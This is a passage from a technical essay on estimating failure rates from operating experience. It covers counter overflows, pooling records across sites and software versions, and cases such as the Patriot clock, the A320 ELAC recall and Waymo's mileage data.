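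In November 2019 the computer maker HPE learned from a supplier that certain solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 powered-on hours (3 years, 270 days and 8 hours). Neither the drive nor its data would be recoverable. The number is 2^15, one more than a signed 16-bit counter can hold. StorageNewsletter's *HPE Firmware to Fix SSD Failure* (2019) reproduces the bulletin in which HPE urged customers to install new firmware at once. StorageReview's *HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs* relays HPE's warning that drives put into service together would probably fail together. An owner who kept a backup on another affected drive of the same age could have lost both copies.

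Restarting would not have helped, because the limit applies to a drive's lifetime hours. The fault does not show up in a young fleet. Twelve thousand drives that have each been on for three years have accumulated 315 million hours, more than the 300 million that would support SIL 4 at 95% confidence. If all of them started on the same day and stayed on, they would all fail about nine months after the three-year mark.

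In February 2020, HPE learned of a second defect, which caused drives to fail at 40,000 hours of operation. It used the dates it began shipping the affected drives to calculate that, except for one product, none could fail before October. HPE needed the age of the oldest drives for this calculation and could not have used the fleet's total hours instead.

### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. According to the US General Accounting Office's report to Congress, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, so each tick added an error of about 95 billionths of a second. The error reached 0.0034 seconds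 after one hour and 0.34 seconds after 100 hours.

The computer used the time to predict where the radar should next look for a target. After 20 hours the prediction was 137 metres off, and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and the error had grown to 687 metres.

The designers had expected a Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A thousand eight-hour runs would therefore have produced 8,000 hours of operation without this failure, while one day-long run against a Scud would have exposed it. Two batteries switched on together would also have had the same timing error at the same time, so neither could have served as a backup for the other.

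Frequent updates can also hide such a fault. The project office changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and installing each change required shutting the system down for at least one or two hours, which restarted its clock.

The Patriot's error, unlike an overflow, was measurable long before it caused a failure. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their batteries, and two weeks before the attack the recordings showed that the radar's search window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system lost its target at a 50% shift, and since the shift grew in proportion to time, a simple extrapolation would have given the limit of 20 hours.

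GAO found that Army officials did not use the data in this way because they assumed that nobody else ran a battery for eight hours or more. They corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack. They had also warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how long. A short run can be informative about faults that build up gradually if someone measures the buildup, such as clock error or memory in use, rather than only counting failures.

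### One run as one trial

Faults like these give Ladkin and Littlewood good reason to treat an operating system's whole run, from boot-up to shut-down, as one trial. The 500th hour of a run begins with whatever the previous 499 hours left in memory, so dividing a 1,000-hour run into 1,000 trials treats different starting conditions as the same.

Suppose the client with 100 million logged hours had collected them in 100,000 runs of 1,000 hours. Counting runs as trials gives a 95% bound of 3 in 100,000 on the chance that such a run fails. Spread over 1,000 hours, this is an average of 3 failures per 100 million hours, the same as 3/T. The stricter way of counting therefore gives an equally tight bound if future runs are also 1,000 hours long, and it doesn't require a constant failure rate.

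The client cannot apply the result to other run lengths. The log contains no evidence about the second thousand hours of a 2,000-hour run. The average hourly figure is also too low a bound for a user who reboots every hour. All the risk might lie in the first hour of a run, so the bound for each one-hour run remains 3 in 100,000, a thousand times that average.

A designer can shorten the trials by making the software reset itself. Ladkin and Littlewood accept functions that return to their initial state at predetermined times. But the reset must be complete. The HPE drives kept their count of hours through every restart, so for that fault one trial lasts the whole life of a drive.

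### Recording how long each run lasted

The remedy is to record the length of every run as well as the total. According to NIST, such a log should give each unit's running time if it did not fail, and otherwise the time of the failure or the interval in which it occurred. An assessor can then count how many runs lasted at least any given length of time. If there were no failures, dividing 3 by this count gives the 95% bound on the chance of failing within that time, provided the count is not very small.

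For example, a fleet might have about 3 million failure-free hours in 60,000 runs, of which 50,000 lasted a day, 9,900 lasted a week, 97 lasted 1,000 hours and three lasted 10,000 hours.

| Length of run | Runs at least this long | 95% bound from those runs | 95% bound from the total, assuming a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 1 week | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
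| 1,000 hours | 100 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 hours | 3 | 63% | 1% |

For runs of up to a week, the two bounds are close. For 1,000 hours, the total gives a bound 30 times lower than the long runs alone support, and the difference comes entirely from an assumption about the failure rate.

An assessor should make claims only about run lengths up to the longest one with enough runs on record. The number needed depends on the claim. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below 1% takes about 300 runs of the full length. This fleet has enough runs to support that claim for a week but not for 1,000 hours, and another 3 million hours of day-long runs would not change that.

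The count is also reliable only if runs ended for reasons unrelated to the unit's condition. If operators restart a unit whenever it becomes slow, the log will show a short run without failure where a longer run would have failed. Such a restart should count as a failure when the claim is about long runs.

If a system can't be tested in long runs, its owner can shorten the runs in service. The FAA required this in 2015, when it ordered operators of the Boeing 787 to switch the power off at least every 120 days, less than half the time the counter takes to overflow. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that order with a requirement to install new software. More frequent restarts may trigger more start-up faults, but a fleet with many short runs will have tested start-up thoroughly.

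## Sites with different failure rates

Units at different sites often don't meet the condition of having the same failure rate, because their surroundings, use and maintenance differ. Suppose ten sites each run the same type of pump for 100,000 hours. Nine have a failure rate of one per million hours, and the tenth has 100 per million. On average, the nine sites will have 0.9 failures between them and the tenth will have ten, so the pooled estimate will be about 11 per million hours, which is eleven times too high for the nine sites and nine times too low for the tenth. For a pump that runs day and night, the pooled rate implies a 9% chance of a failure in the next year. The real chance is under 1% at the nine sites and 58% at the tenth.

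The size of the error also depends on how many hours each site ran. If the tenth site had logged only 10,000 of the million hours, the ten sites would have had about two failures in total. The pooled rate would then be about 2 per million hours, one-fiftieth of the tenth site's own rate. A pooled rate best fits the sites with the most hours, and a site with a problem may have few hours because it is new.

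### Where the differences come from

Rausand's lecture slides, *Reliability Databases*, adjust a general failure rate to one plant. The component fails 2.6 times per million hours under ordinary offshore conditions, where operators test and inspect it once a year. At this plant, it sits 400 metres under the sea, its design has recently changed, and operators still test it every year but inspect it only every five years. But its automatic diagnostics detect more faults than usual. The analyst gives each factor a score and a weight, and the weights add up to one. The score is 1 for ordinary conditions, 0.5 for easier ones and 5 for harsher ones, except that the depth scores 10. The weighted scores add up to 3.9, so the estimate for this plant is 10.2 failures per million hours.

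The weights and scores are largely judgement. Rausand points out that the method does not specify how far a score should be from 1. If the analyst had scored the depth at 5, like the other harsh conditions, the answer would have been 7.6 per million. The calculation is still useful because the analyst has to list how a plant differs from those in the record.

Some differences in failure rate arise only because sites record failures differently. OREDA (2018), a joint project that collects failure data from oil and gas installations, distinguishes three grades of failure. A critical failure immediately stops the equipment from working, a degraded failure leaves it working less well, and an incipient failure is an imperfection with no immediate effect. A site that logs all three grades will look less reliable than one that has identical equipment but logs only critical failures.

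### A test for poolability

Sites are *poolable* if one failure rate could fit them all. NUREG/CR-6823, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on estimating such rates, checks this with Pearson's chi-square test. Idaho National Laboratory's *Pooling*, a help page for software that runs the test, gives the steps. The analyst divides all failures by all hours to get a common rate, then multiplies this rate by each site's hours to get the number of failures to expect there. With n for a site's actual failures and e for its expected failures, the test statistic is

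X² = sum over all sites of (n - e)²/e

If the sites share one rate, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of sites minus one. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm rejects the common rate when X² is above the 95th percentile of that distribution.

The table shows the calculation for five invented sites with 20 failures in 2 million hours, or 10 per million.

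| Site | Hours | Failures | Expected | (n - e)²/e | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | -0.8 |
| B | 500,000 | 4 | 5 | 0.20 | -0.4 |
| C | 400,000 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | -0.5 |
| D | 300,000 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | -0.6 |
| E | 200,000 | 7 | 2 | 12.50 | +3.5 |
| All | 2,000,000 | 20 | 20 | 13.95 | |

The total of 13.95 exceeds the threshold for five sites, 9.49, so the analyst rejects the common rate. A site's residual is the square root of its contribution to that total, with a plus sign if the site had more failures than expected. Nearly all of the total comes from site E, so the analyst can start looking for a cause there.

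The test needs a fair number of failures. Idaho National Laboratory's software gives a mild warning if any expected count is below 1.0 and a stronger one if any is below 0.5, because low counts can make false alarms too frequent. If ten sites have equal hours and two failures in total, and both failures happen at the same site, X² is 18, which is above the threshold of 16.9 for ten sites. This happens by chance one time in ten, so the false-alarm risk is 10% instead of the intended 5%.

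Passing the test is weak evidence that sites have the same failure rate. Suppose two sites have run for the same length of time and had 15 failures in total, and one site's true failure rate is twice the other's. The test will detect the difference only if the failures split 12 to 3 or more unevenly, which happens about one time in five.

### Failure-free records

When no site has had a failure, the estimated common rate and all the expected counts are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. No other test can detect differences between the sites from such a record, because any two sets of rates with the same average, weighted by hours, make a failure-free record equally likely. For example, ten sites with 100,000 hours each have a 5% chance of a failure-free record if they all fail three times per million hours, and the same chance if nine never fail and the tenth fails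 30 times per million hours.

A clean record from these ten sites therefore supports a 95% bound of 3 per million for the average site, but only 30 per million for any particular site, which is the same bound that site's own hours would give. The other nine sites' records can lower that bound only if the assessor has another reason to believe the sites are similar, such as shared maintenance procedures or measurements of the conditions at each site.

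### Partial pooling

An assessor who rejects a common rate does not have to fall back on each site's own record. *Partial pooling* estimates a site's rate from its own record and from the way rates vary across all the sites. The usual version for failures over time is the gamma-Poisson model, which has two levels:

- Each site has its own failure rate r, and these rates follow a gamma distribution across sites. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/b. Its density is proportional to r^(a-1) × exp(-br).
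- Given its rate, a site that runs for t hours has a Poisson number of failures with mean rt. The chance of n failures is proportional to r^n × exp(-rt).

By Bayes' theorem, the plausibility of each rate after seeing the site's record is the product of the two expressions, r^(a+n-1) × exp(-(b+t)r). This is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + t in place of b, so the estimate for the site is

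(a + n)/(b + t)

The estimate is the failure rate the site would have if a failures in b hours were added to its own record of n failures in t hours. It is also a weighted average of the site's own rate n/t, with weight t/(b + t), and the general mean a/b, with weight b/(b + t). The estimate is close to the general mean when t is small compared with b, and moves toward the site's own rate as t grows.

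*Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* (Kelly and Atwood, 2008) fits the model to 23 records of loss of offsite power, in which a nuclear plant loses its electricity supply from the grid. The records contain 29 events in about 332 years. The best fit is a = 2.1 and b = 23 years, which gives a mean of 0.09 events a year. The table shows the estimates for three of the records and for a plant with no record.

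| Record | Own rate per year | Partially pooled rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 3.9 years | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 5 events in 21.5 years | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| No events in 26.3 years | 0 | 0.04 |
| No record yet | none | 0.09 |

The top two records have nearly the same observed rate, but the model moves the shorter one much further towards the mean, because a single event in four years could easily be bad luck. It also gives the plant with no events a rate above zero, which is more believable than predicting that the plant will never lose its supply.

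In Kelly and Atwood's fit to these 23 records, the middle 90% of rates runs from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. A single pooled rate would have hidden this tenfold range, though they describe the variation between the sources as small. An analyst who relied on the chi-square test could have pooled the records completely, because the test gives 31.9, just under the threshold of 33.9.

### Three ways to estimate the spread

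The analyst has to estimate a and b before using the formula. In *empirical Bayes*, the analyst picks the values that make the observed failure counts across all the sites most probable, then treats those values as known. Full *hierarchical Bayes* gives a and b prior distributions and averages over the values that fit the data reasonably well. Its ranges tend to be wider because they include the uncertainty about a and b, which is large when there are only a few sites.

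Hierarchical Bayes usually requires simulation, which can go wrong. In Kelly and Atwood's first attempt on the offsite power data, two simulation runs still gave different results after more than a million steps, because a and b were almost perfectly correlated. They rewrote the model in terms of the mean and the relative spread, and the runs gave similar results within a few thousand steps.

The offshore industry uses a simpler calculation. SINTEF's *OREDA Handbook* describes a two-part publication, in which the first part explains the estimation procedures and the second contains the resulting tables of failure data. Only companies in the project have access to the underlying database. The OREDA estimator reuses X² from the poolability test. If C sites shared one rate, X² would average about C - 1, so any excess suggests a real spread. With θ for the pooled rate, T for the total hours and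 t for each site's hours, the estimated variance of the rates across sites is

σ² = θ × (X² - (C - 1)) / (T - (sum of t²)/T)

or zero if this is negative. The estimated mean is an average of the sites' own rates, in which each site has weight 1/(θ/t + σ²). When σ² is zero, the weights are proportional to hours and the result is the ordinary pooled rate. When σ² is very large, all sites count almost equally, however long each has run. This stops one big installation from dominating the average. A gamma distribution with the estimated mean and variance then describes the spread.

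The three methods give nearly the same results on the offsite power data. The rows for the Bayesian methods show Kelly and Atwood's results, and the last row shows the results of applying the OREDA formulas to the same records.

| Method | Mean rate per year | Middle 90% of rates |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bayes, gamma | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Hierarchical Bayes, gamma | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Hierarchical Bayes, lognormal | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
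| OREDA | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

The choice of distribution matters much more when sites differ greatly. In Kelly and Atwood's other example, failure rates of digital control equipment differ so much between sources that many of their 95% intervals do not overlap. From the same data, the mean rate was 0.09 with a gamma distribution across sources and 1.1 with a lognormal distribution, which has a longer upper tail. The lognormal mean is about twelve times the gamma mean and lies above the 95th percentile of its own distribution.

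Other summaries depended much less on the choice of distribution. The median was 0.011 with the gamma and 0.007 with the lognormal, and the 95th percentile was 0.43 and 0.55 respectively. Kelly and Atwood suggest the median as a more representative figure in such cases. For a safety claim, the 95th percentile is a better choice, because half of the sites have a rate above the median.

Kelly and Atwood also warn against setting the prior for the spread by looking at the data. An earlier analysis of the control equipment did this, and its prior was too narrow, which cut off the upper tail and lowered the mean to 0.29.

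### A check against later reactor records

The predictions of all these methods can be checked against later failures. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018) did this in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, using failure records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps for US reactors. They chose five types of component: accumulators, air handling units, chillers, motor-driven compressors and motor-driven pumps. They estimated the rate at which each type failed while running at each plant from the 1998 to 2000 records, then compared these estimates with each plant's actual failure rate from 2001 to 2015.

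They tried nine methods. One used only the plant's own record, and another gave every plant the industry average. A third, the James-Stein estimator, moved every plant's estimate part of the way towards the average. Two more combined a plant's own record with a prior that contains very little information, and the rest were forms of empirical Bayes. One of these, nonparametric empirical Bayes, infers the distribution of failure rates from the failure counts, requiring it to be smooth but not assuming that it is a gamma distribution.

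The chi-square test clearly rejected a common rate, yet the industry average was among the three most accurate methods. The other two were the James-Stein estimator and nonparametric empirical Bayes, which was the best. In some cases, the typical errors of these three were only about half those of the plant's own record. Gribok and colleagues had not expected the industry average to do so well on data that failed the poolability test.

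In their conference slides, Gribok and colleagues report 55 pump failures in 9.3 million pump-hours over the first three years, an industry rate of 5.9 per million hours. An average plant had about 94,000 pump-hours, so one failure more or less changed its estimated rate by about 11 per million hours, nearly twice the industry rate. The table gives rates per million hours for five plants, calculated from the figures in the slides.

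| Plant | Failures 1998–2000 | Own rate 1998–2000 | Own rate 2001–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 94 | 5 | 30 | 4.4 |
| 95 | 3 | 22 | 4.9 |

For four of the five plants, the industry average of 5.9 was a far better forecast than the plant's own early rate. The high early rates at three of the plants were mostly due to bad luck.

Under the gamma-Poisson model, the squared error averaged over all sites is (a/b)/t for a site's own rate and a/b² for the general mean. These are equal when t = b, so a site's own rate is the better estimate when its record is longer than b hours. Only two of the 23 offsite power records are that long. Adding sites does not change this comparison, but it makes the chi-square test more sensitive. In a large industry, the test can therefore reject a common rate long before individual plants have enough hours for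 their own rates to be better estimates than the general mean.

Neither the average nor the best method, nonparametric empirical Bayes, was a good forecast for every plant. At 33 of the 99 plants with motor-driven pumps, the empirical Bayes estimate was further from the later failure rate than the plant's own record was.

| Component | Plants | Plants where the own record was closer |
|---|---|---|
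| Accumulators | 34 | 13 |
| Air handling units | 34 | 14 |
| Chillers | 22 | 3 |
| Motor-driven compressors | 29 | 12 |
| Motor-driven pumps | 99 | 33 |

(One of the slides gives 38 plants for the pumps instead of 33.)

These counts probably make the plants' own records look more accurate than they are. There were only 55 early pump failures, so at least 40 plants had none, and their own records gave an estimated failure rate of zero. If such a plant also had no later failures, as at plant 3, its record counts as perfectly accurate, although no pump has a failure rate of zero. The later rates are also rough, since 168 pump failures in 15 years is an average of fewer than two per plant.

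Pump failures across the industry also fell, from 5.9 per million hours in the earlier period to 3.3 in the later one. A chi-square test of the difference gives 13.8, above the threshold of 3.84. An average from the early years was therefore too high for the typical plant later on, which again favours estimates of zero. Handbooks can have the same problem. To have enough data on topside equipment, OREDA's 2009 edition included some data from its 2002 edition, whose sources went back to 1993.

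### What this means for one site

Gribok and colleagues conclude that empirical Bayes improves accuracy across an industry, but not necessarily at a specific plant. They add that it can do the most harm at a plant with an unusually high failure rate, because it moves that plant's estimate down towards the others. This is a serious weakness in a safety argument, because a plant that underestimates its failure rate may install too little protection. Their measure of error weights overestimates and underestimates equally, so it does not reflect this danger.

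The OREDA formulas give the five sites in the worked table a mean of 11.7 failures per million hours and a standard deviation of 8.0, which corresponds to a = 2.1 and b = 180,000 hours. Partial pooling then lowers the estimate for site E from its own rate of 35 per million to (2.1 + 7)/(180,000 + 200,000), or 24 per million. The lower figure is the better estimate if site E was unlucky, but it is a third too low if the site has a maintenance problem.

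The formula cannot distinguish these cases. It treats the sites as *exchangeable*, meaning the analyst had no reason, before seeing the failures, to expect a higher rate at one site than at another. If site E is the only one under the sea, the analyst did have a reason, and should not move site E's estimate towards those of the dry sites. Analysts can allow for such differences by using Rausand's weighted scores or, if there are enough undersea sites, by grouping them separately.

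A claim about one site should use an upper limit as well as the estimate. For the plant with five losses of power in 21.5 years, the 95% upper limit from its own record alone is 0.49 a year. The updated gamma distribution, with a = 7.1 and b = 44.5 years, has a 95th percentile of 0.27 a year. Including the other 22 records almost halves the upper limit, but this is legitimate only if the plant is exchangeable with the others.

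### A site outside the record

A buyer about to install the equipment has no operating hours of its own, so the new site's failure rate is best treated as a random draw from the spread of rates across existing sites. In the offsite power data, the 95th percentile of that spread is about 0.2 events a year. The 95% bound on the pooled rate, from 29 events in 332 years, is only 0.12. That bound reflects uncertainty about the average plant and leaves out differences between plants, so it is too low as a limit for a new plant.

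More hours at the existing sites will bring the pooled bound closer to the true average, but they won't make the sites more alike, so the buyer needs data from more sites. Suppose an assessor has watched ten randomly chosen sites for long enough to know their rates exactly. If a share q of all sites have rates no higher than some limit, the chance that all ten fall within it is q^10, which is about 5% when q is 74%. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident only that at least about 74% of all sites have rates no higher than the worst of the ten. Raising that share to 95% at the same confidence takes 59 sites.

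Even this assumes that the recorded sites are a random sample of the places where people might install the equipment. A supplier's first customers may have the best-trained staff or the easiest conditions, and the next buyer may have neither.

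## Copies that differ in version or configuration

Two units with the same product name can have different failure rates, even at the same site, because one runs a later software version or contains a different chip. In a pooled record, two units count as the same item if they fail on exactly the same inputs. Nobody can check every input, so assessors compare the units' code, settings and hardware.

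### What can differ

Copies differ most obviously in software version. By Schäbe and Braband's rule, even a bug fix usually ends the old version's operating record, and under the railway standard they quote, suppliers should document minor changes during the operating period. They mention that a record spanning several versions could be used with a *reliability growth* model, in which the failure rate changes as developers improve the software. Such a model needs an assumption about how each change affected the rate.

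Units with identical code may have different functions switched on. Suppose 1,000 controllers have together run 3 million hours without failure, but only 50 owners use the optional remote control. If all the units ran equally long, only 150,000 of those hours are evidence about remote control, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 20 per million hours, instead of the one per million that all 3 million hours would give.

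The compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can also make copies behave differently. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, points out that compilers can add behaviour that is absent from the source code, and that a chip may not carry out every instruction as its makers intended. He treats these effects as hidden inputs because they depend on machine state that is not visible in the source code. Two units built from the same source with different compilers can therefore fail on different inputs.

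Connected equipment can alter the failure rate of software that nobody has touched, as another of Ladkin's examples shows.

### A new chip for an old program

Ladkin imagines a supplier of temperature sensors whose main software, version 1.4, has run for half a million hours in 100 units without a dangerous failure. The maker of the sensor's 8-bit peripheral chips replaces them with a compatible 16-bit model. The maker provides formal verification, static analysis and test results to show that the new chip treats the old instructions exactly as the old chip did. The supplier concludes that the drivers, the small programs that operate these chips, will deviate from their old behaviour at most once in 100 million hours. An assessor accepts this, so the drivers' operating hours on the old chips still count.

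The supplier then assumes that the main software's hours carry over too, since its code is unchanged. But the next customer's plant exposes the sensor to extreme heat and caustic air for a few hours every day. Earlier customers' plants rarely reached such conditions, and when they did, they shut down afterwards, which restarted the software. The new chips are more sensitive to these conditions and raise more *exceptions*, which are signals that something has gone wrong. Version 1.4 sometimes receives four exceptions at once, which had never happened before. Its log has room for only two such events, and the third crashes the program. The sensor fails about every two weeks, although its SIL 1 rating allows about one failure in eleven years.

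The evidence about the drivers was sound, but it covered only how the new chips execute instructions, not how often they raise exceptions in the heat. An assessor who wants to count operating hours from before a hardware change therefore has to consider everything the new part sends to the rest of the system, including its error signals. According to Ladkin, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires only "sufficiently similar" use and would not even have required the evidence about the drivers.

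### Inherited and introduced faults

The failure rate of a changed version has two parts:

r(new) = r(inherited) + r(introduced)

The inherited part covers failures the old version would also have had in the same use. The introduced part covers failures that happen only because of the change. These usually come from new faults, but they can also come from an old fault if the change gives it a new trigger, as the new chips did.

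Operating hours from an old version are evidence only about what the new version inherits from it. Suppose the old version has run for 10 million hours without failure and the new one for 100,000. At 95% confidence, inherited faults cause at most 3 failures per 10 million hours, but faults introduced by the change could cause up to 3 per 100,000 hours, a rate 100 times as high. Pooling all the hours would give a bound of about 3 failures per 10 million hours for the new version, which is correct only if the change cannot cause any failures.

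The new version's own 100,000 hours test for both inherited faults and faults introduced by the change, so they already limit its total failure rate to 3 per 100,000 hours. The old version's hours improve this bound only when there is a separate argument about the change. If an analysis shows that introduced faults can cause at most one failure per million hours, the total is at most about 1.3 per million, because the old record limits failures from inherited faults to 0.3 per million.

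A strict rule against carrying over hours penalises suppliers who fix bugs. In Ladkin's example, the supplier rewrites the log, releases version 1.5 and collects half a million clean hours again. A new client then asks for SIL 2, which requires 3 million hours. (Ladkin gives this figure for 90% confidence, but by the 3/T rule it corresponds to 95%.) With 100 units in service, the supplier would need nearly three more years. The client buys from a competitor that logs less and never changes its software. The competitor's product qualifies because its development followed the standard's procedures.

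### Four ways to treat the old hours

The simplest method is to count only operating hours from identical versions. This requires no judgement about the effect of a change, but the count restarts with every update, so software that changes often accumulates few hours per version. A fleet of 1,000 units running continuously with monthly updates collects 730,000 hours per version, which supports an upper bound of about 4 failures per million hours. The fleet would need more than 4,000 units to reach SIL 2 before the next update.

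An *impact analysis* traces which parts of a system a change can affect. The supplier in Ladkin's example separates the part of version 1.4 that processes sensor readings from the part that writes the log, and shows that the new log does not interfere with the old processing. In principle, the processing part could then keep credit for its past operating hours. Ladkin still does not let version 1.5 qualify on version 1.4's record, because the supplier may not have been detecting that version's failures reliably. His example also shows how an impact analysis can miss a hazard, since a log that seems harmless can overflow and stop the sensor.

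Another option is to discount the old hours with a *power prior*, which raises the probability of the old record to a power a between 0 and 1. For T clean hours, this turns exp(-rT) into exp(-arT), so each old hour counts as a fraction a of an hour. The table shows the result for 10 million old hours and 100,000 new ones.

| Weight a of an old hour | Hours counted | 95% bound per million hours |
|---|---|---|
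| 0 | 100,000 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 200,000 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 million | 0.6 |
| 1 | 10.1 million | 0.3 |

The bound varies a hundredfold depending on the value of *a*, and we cannot tell from two failure-free records which value is right. Even if the change had added ten failures per million hours, the new version would have had a 37% chance of running for 100,000 hours without a failure.

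Hours on the old version are strong evidence about inherited faults but no evidence about newly introduced ones. Discounting also ignores this difference and treats those hours as weak evidence about the whole failure rate. If the discount factor *a* is fixed at 0.1, another 90 million failure-free hours on the old version would lower the bound on the new version's failure rate from 2.7 to 0.3 per million hours, even though the new version had not run any longer.

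A supplier's record of past updates is better evidence about whether a new update will introduce a fault than operating hours on earlier versions. If none of the supplier's last 60 updates introduced a serious fault, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one does is about 5%. This bound assumes that the next update is of the same kind as the earlier ones and that the supplier ran each version long enough to notice a serious fault.

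A figure like that can be an input to the fourth treatment, *conservative Bayesian inference*. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains the method. An assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence can justify, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and reports the result least favourable to the system. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) apply it to a system that is thought to be better than the older one it replaces.

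A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, whose 10 million clean hours make it practically certain that its rate was below one per million. The claim is that the new version meets SIL 1, with at most 10 failures per million hours. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the new version's rate is one per million and a 10% chance that it is just above 10 per million. The chances of 100,000 clean hours are then 90% and 37%, so the confidence after such a record is

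0.9 × 0.90 / (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.37) = 96%

Without the old record, 95% confidence would take 300,000 hours. The argument is much less helpful for SIL 2, because 100,000 failure-free hours hardly distinguish a rate just above one failure per million hours from half that rate. The assessor's confidence stays at about 90%, the initial judgement about the change.

Using the old version's range of plausible failure rates as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is at least as good, because a partial improvement can make a substandard version harder to detect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old version's rate was one per million hours and a 10% chance that it was 100 per million. With that prior, 100,000 hours without a failure on the new version would raise confidence in the lower rate to more than 99.99%, because the higher rate would almost certainly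 have caused a failure in that time. But the developers may have improved a bad version from 100 per million to 2 per million. It would then pass the same test 82% of the time, and confidence in a rate of one per million would rise only from 90% to 91%.

Users often care more about whether the software will run without failure during its next period of operation than about its failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the worst-case probability that it will do so in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

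Of the four treatments, the conservative argument is the best way to give credit for old hours, because it expresses the judgement about the change as a number that others can challenge. Somebody still has to justify the 90%, most obviously with an impact analysis or a history of past updates.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down during cruise without a command from the crew. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators (BEA), the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened during a switchover of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control pitch and roll, according to the same notice. AirInsight, an aviation news site, reports that passengers were injured and that the crew made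 an emergency landing in Tampa.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the European regulator's current order on the problem, identifies the affected computer as the ELAC B with version L104. Operators had to replace or modify it before the next flight, in most cases by going back to version L103+. EASA's website describes the susceptibility as "introduced by a software update". According to the airline news service ch-aviation, newer aircraft needed only a software change, while some older ones needed new hardware.

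On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 of them still needed the modification. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applies to 2,007 aircraft on the US register, but only about 550 of them were in the affected configuration. The other aircraft, nearly three quarters of the total, could therefore have kept adding trouble-free hours to a record for the "A320 family" without providing any evidence about the faulty combination.

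EASA's directive does not give L104's hours in service. For illustration, 6,000 aircraft each flying eight hours a day would collect 17.5 million hours a year. If L104 had flown on all of them for a year with only this one failure, the 95% bound would be 0.27 failures per million hours. That is about 2,700 times Butler and Finelli's target for life-critical systems, which was one failure in 10 billion hours. Many industries would consider 0.27 failures per million hours excellent, but EASA warned that in the worst case this fault could move the elevator far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

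No amount of operating time on the earlier version could have revealed a weakness introduced with L104. That time made the remedy possible, though, because operators could return to a version with its own service record. EASA's July 2026 directive also lets them install later versions that Airbus approves, each of which will start with no hours in service.

In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list, one contributor found it "flabbergasting" that the developers had got the system right, developed it further and then got it wrong. Another explained that regulators have long required protection against radiation that corrupts stored data. That contributor had worked on equipment that kept three copies of critical values, repaired any copy that differed from the other two and counted the corruptions. Such a count would be useful after an update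 because it shows how often the protection has been needed. Even a million hours of operation would not test the protection if no data were corrupted in that time.

EASA describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor, citing a preliminary assessment by Airbus.

### Waymo's pooled mileage

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a record that combines data from different cities, software releases and hardware. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas it analyses. The table gives the number of crashes per million miles in which any injury was reported.

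| Area | Million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo concludes that its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The latter figures imply that Waymo's vehicles were in about three serious or fatal crashes.

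Waymo's crash counts come from the crash reports that US regulators require. The human rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most, and adjusts the human injury rate upwards because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

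The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies have to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. The institute's reservations are about comparisons with human drivers and between companies. The objection to pooling releases comes instead from Schäbe and Braband's rule, under which most of the 271 million miles belong to products that Waymo has since replaced.

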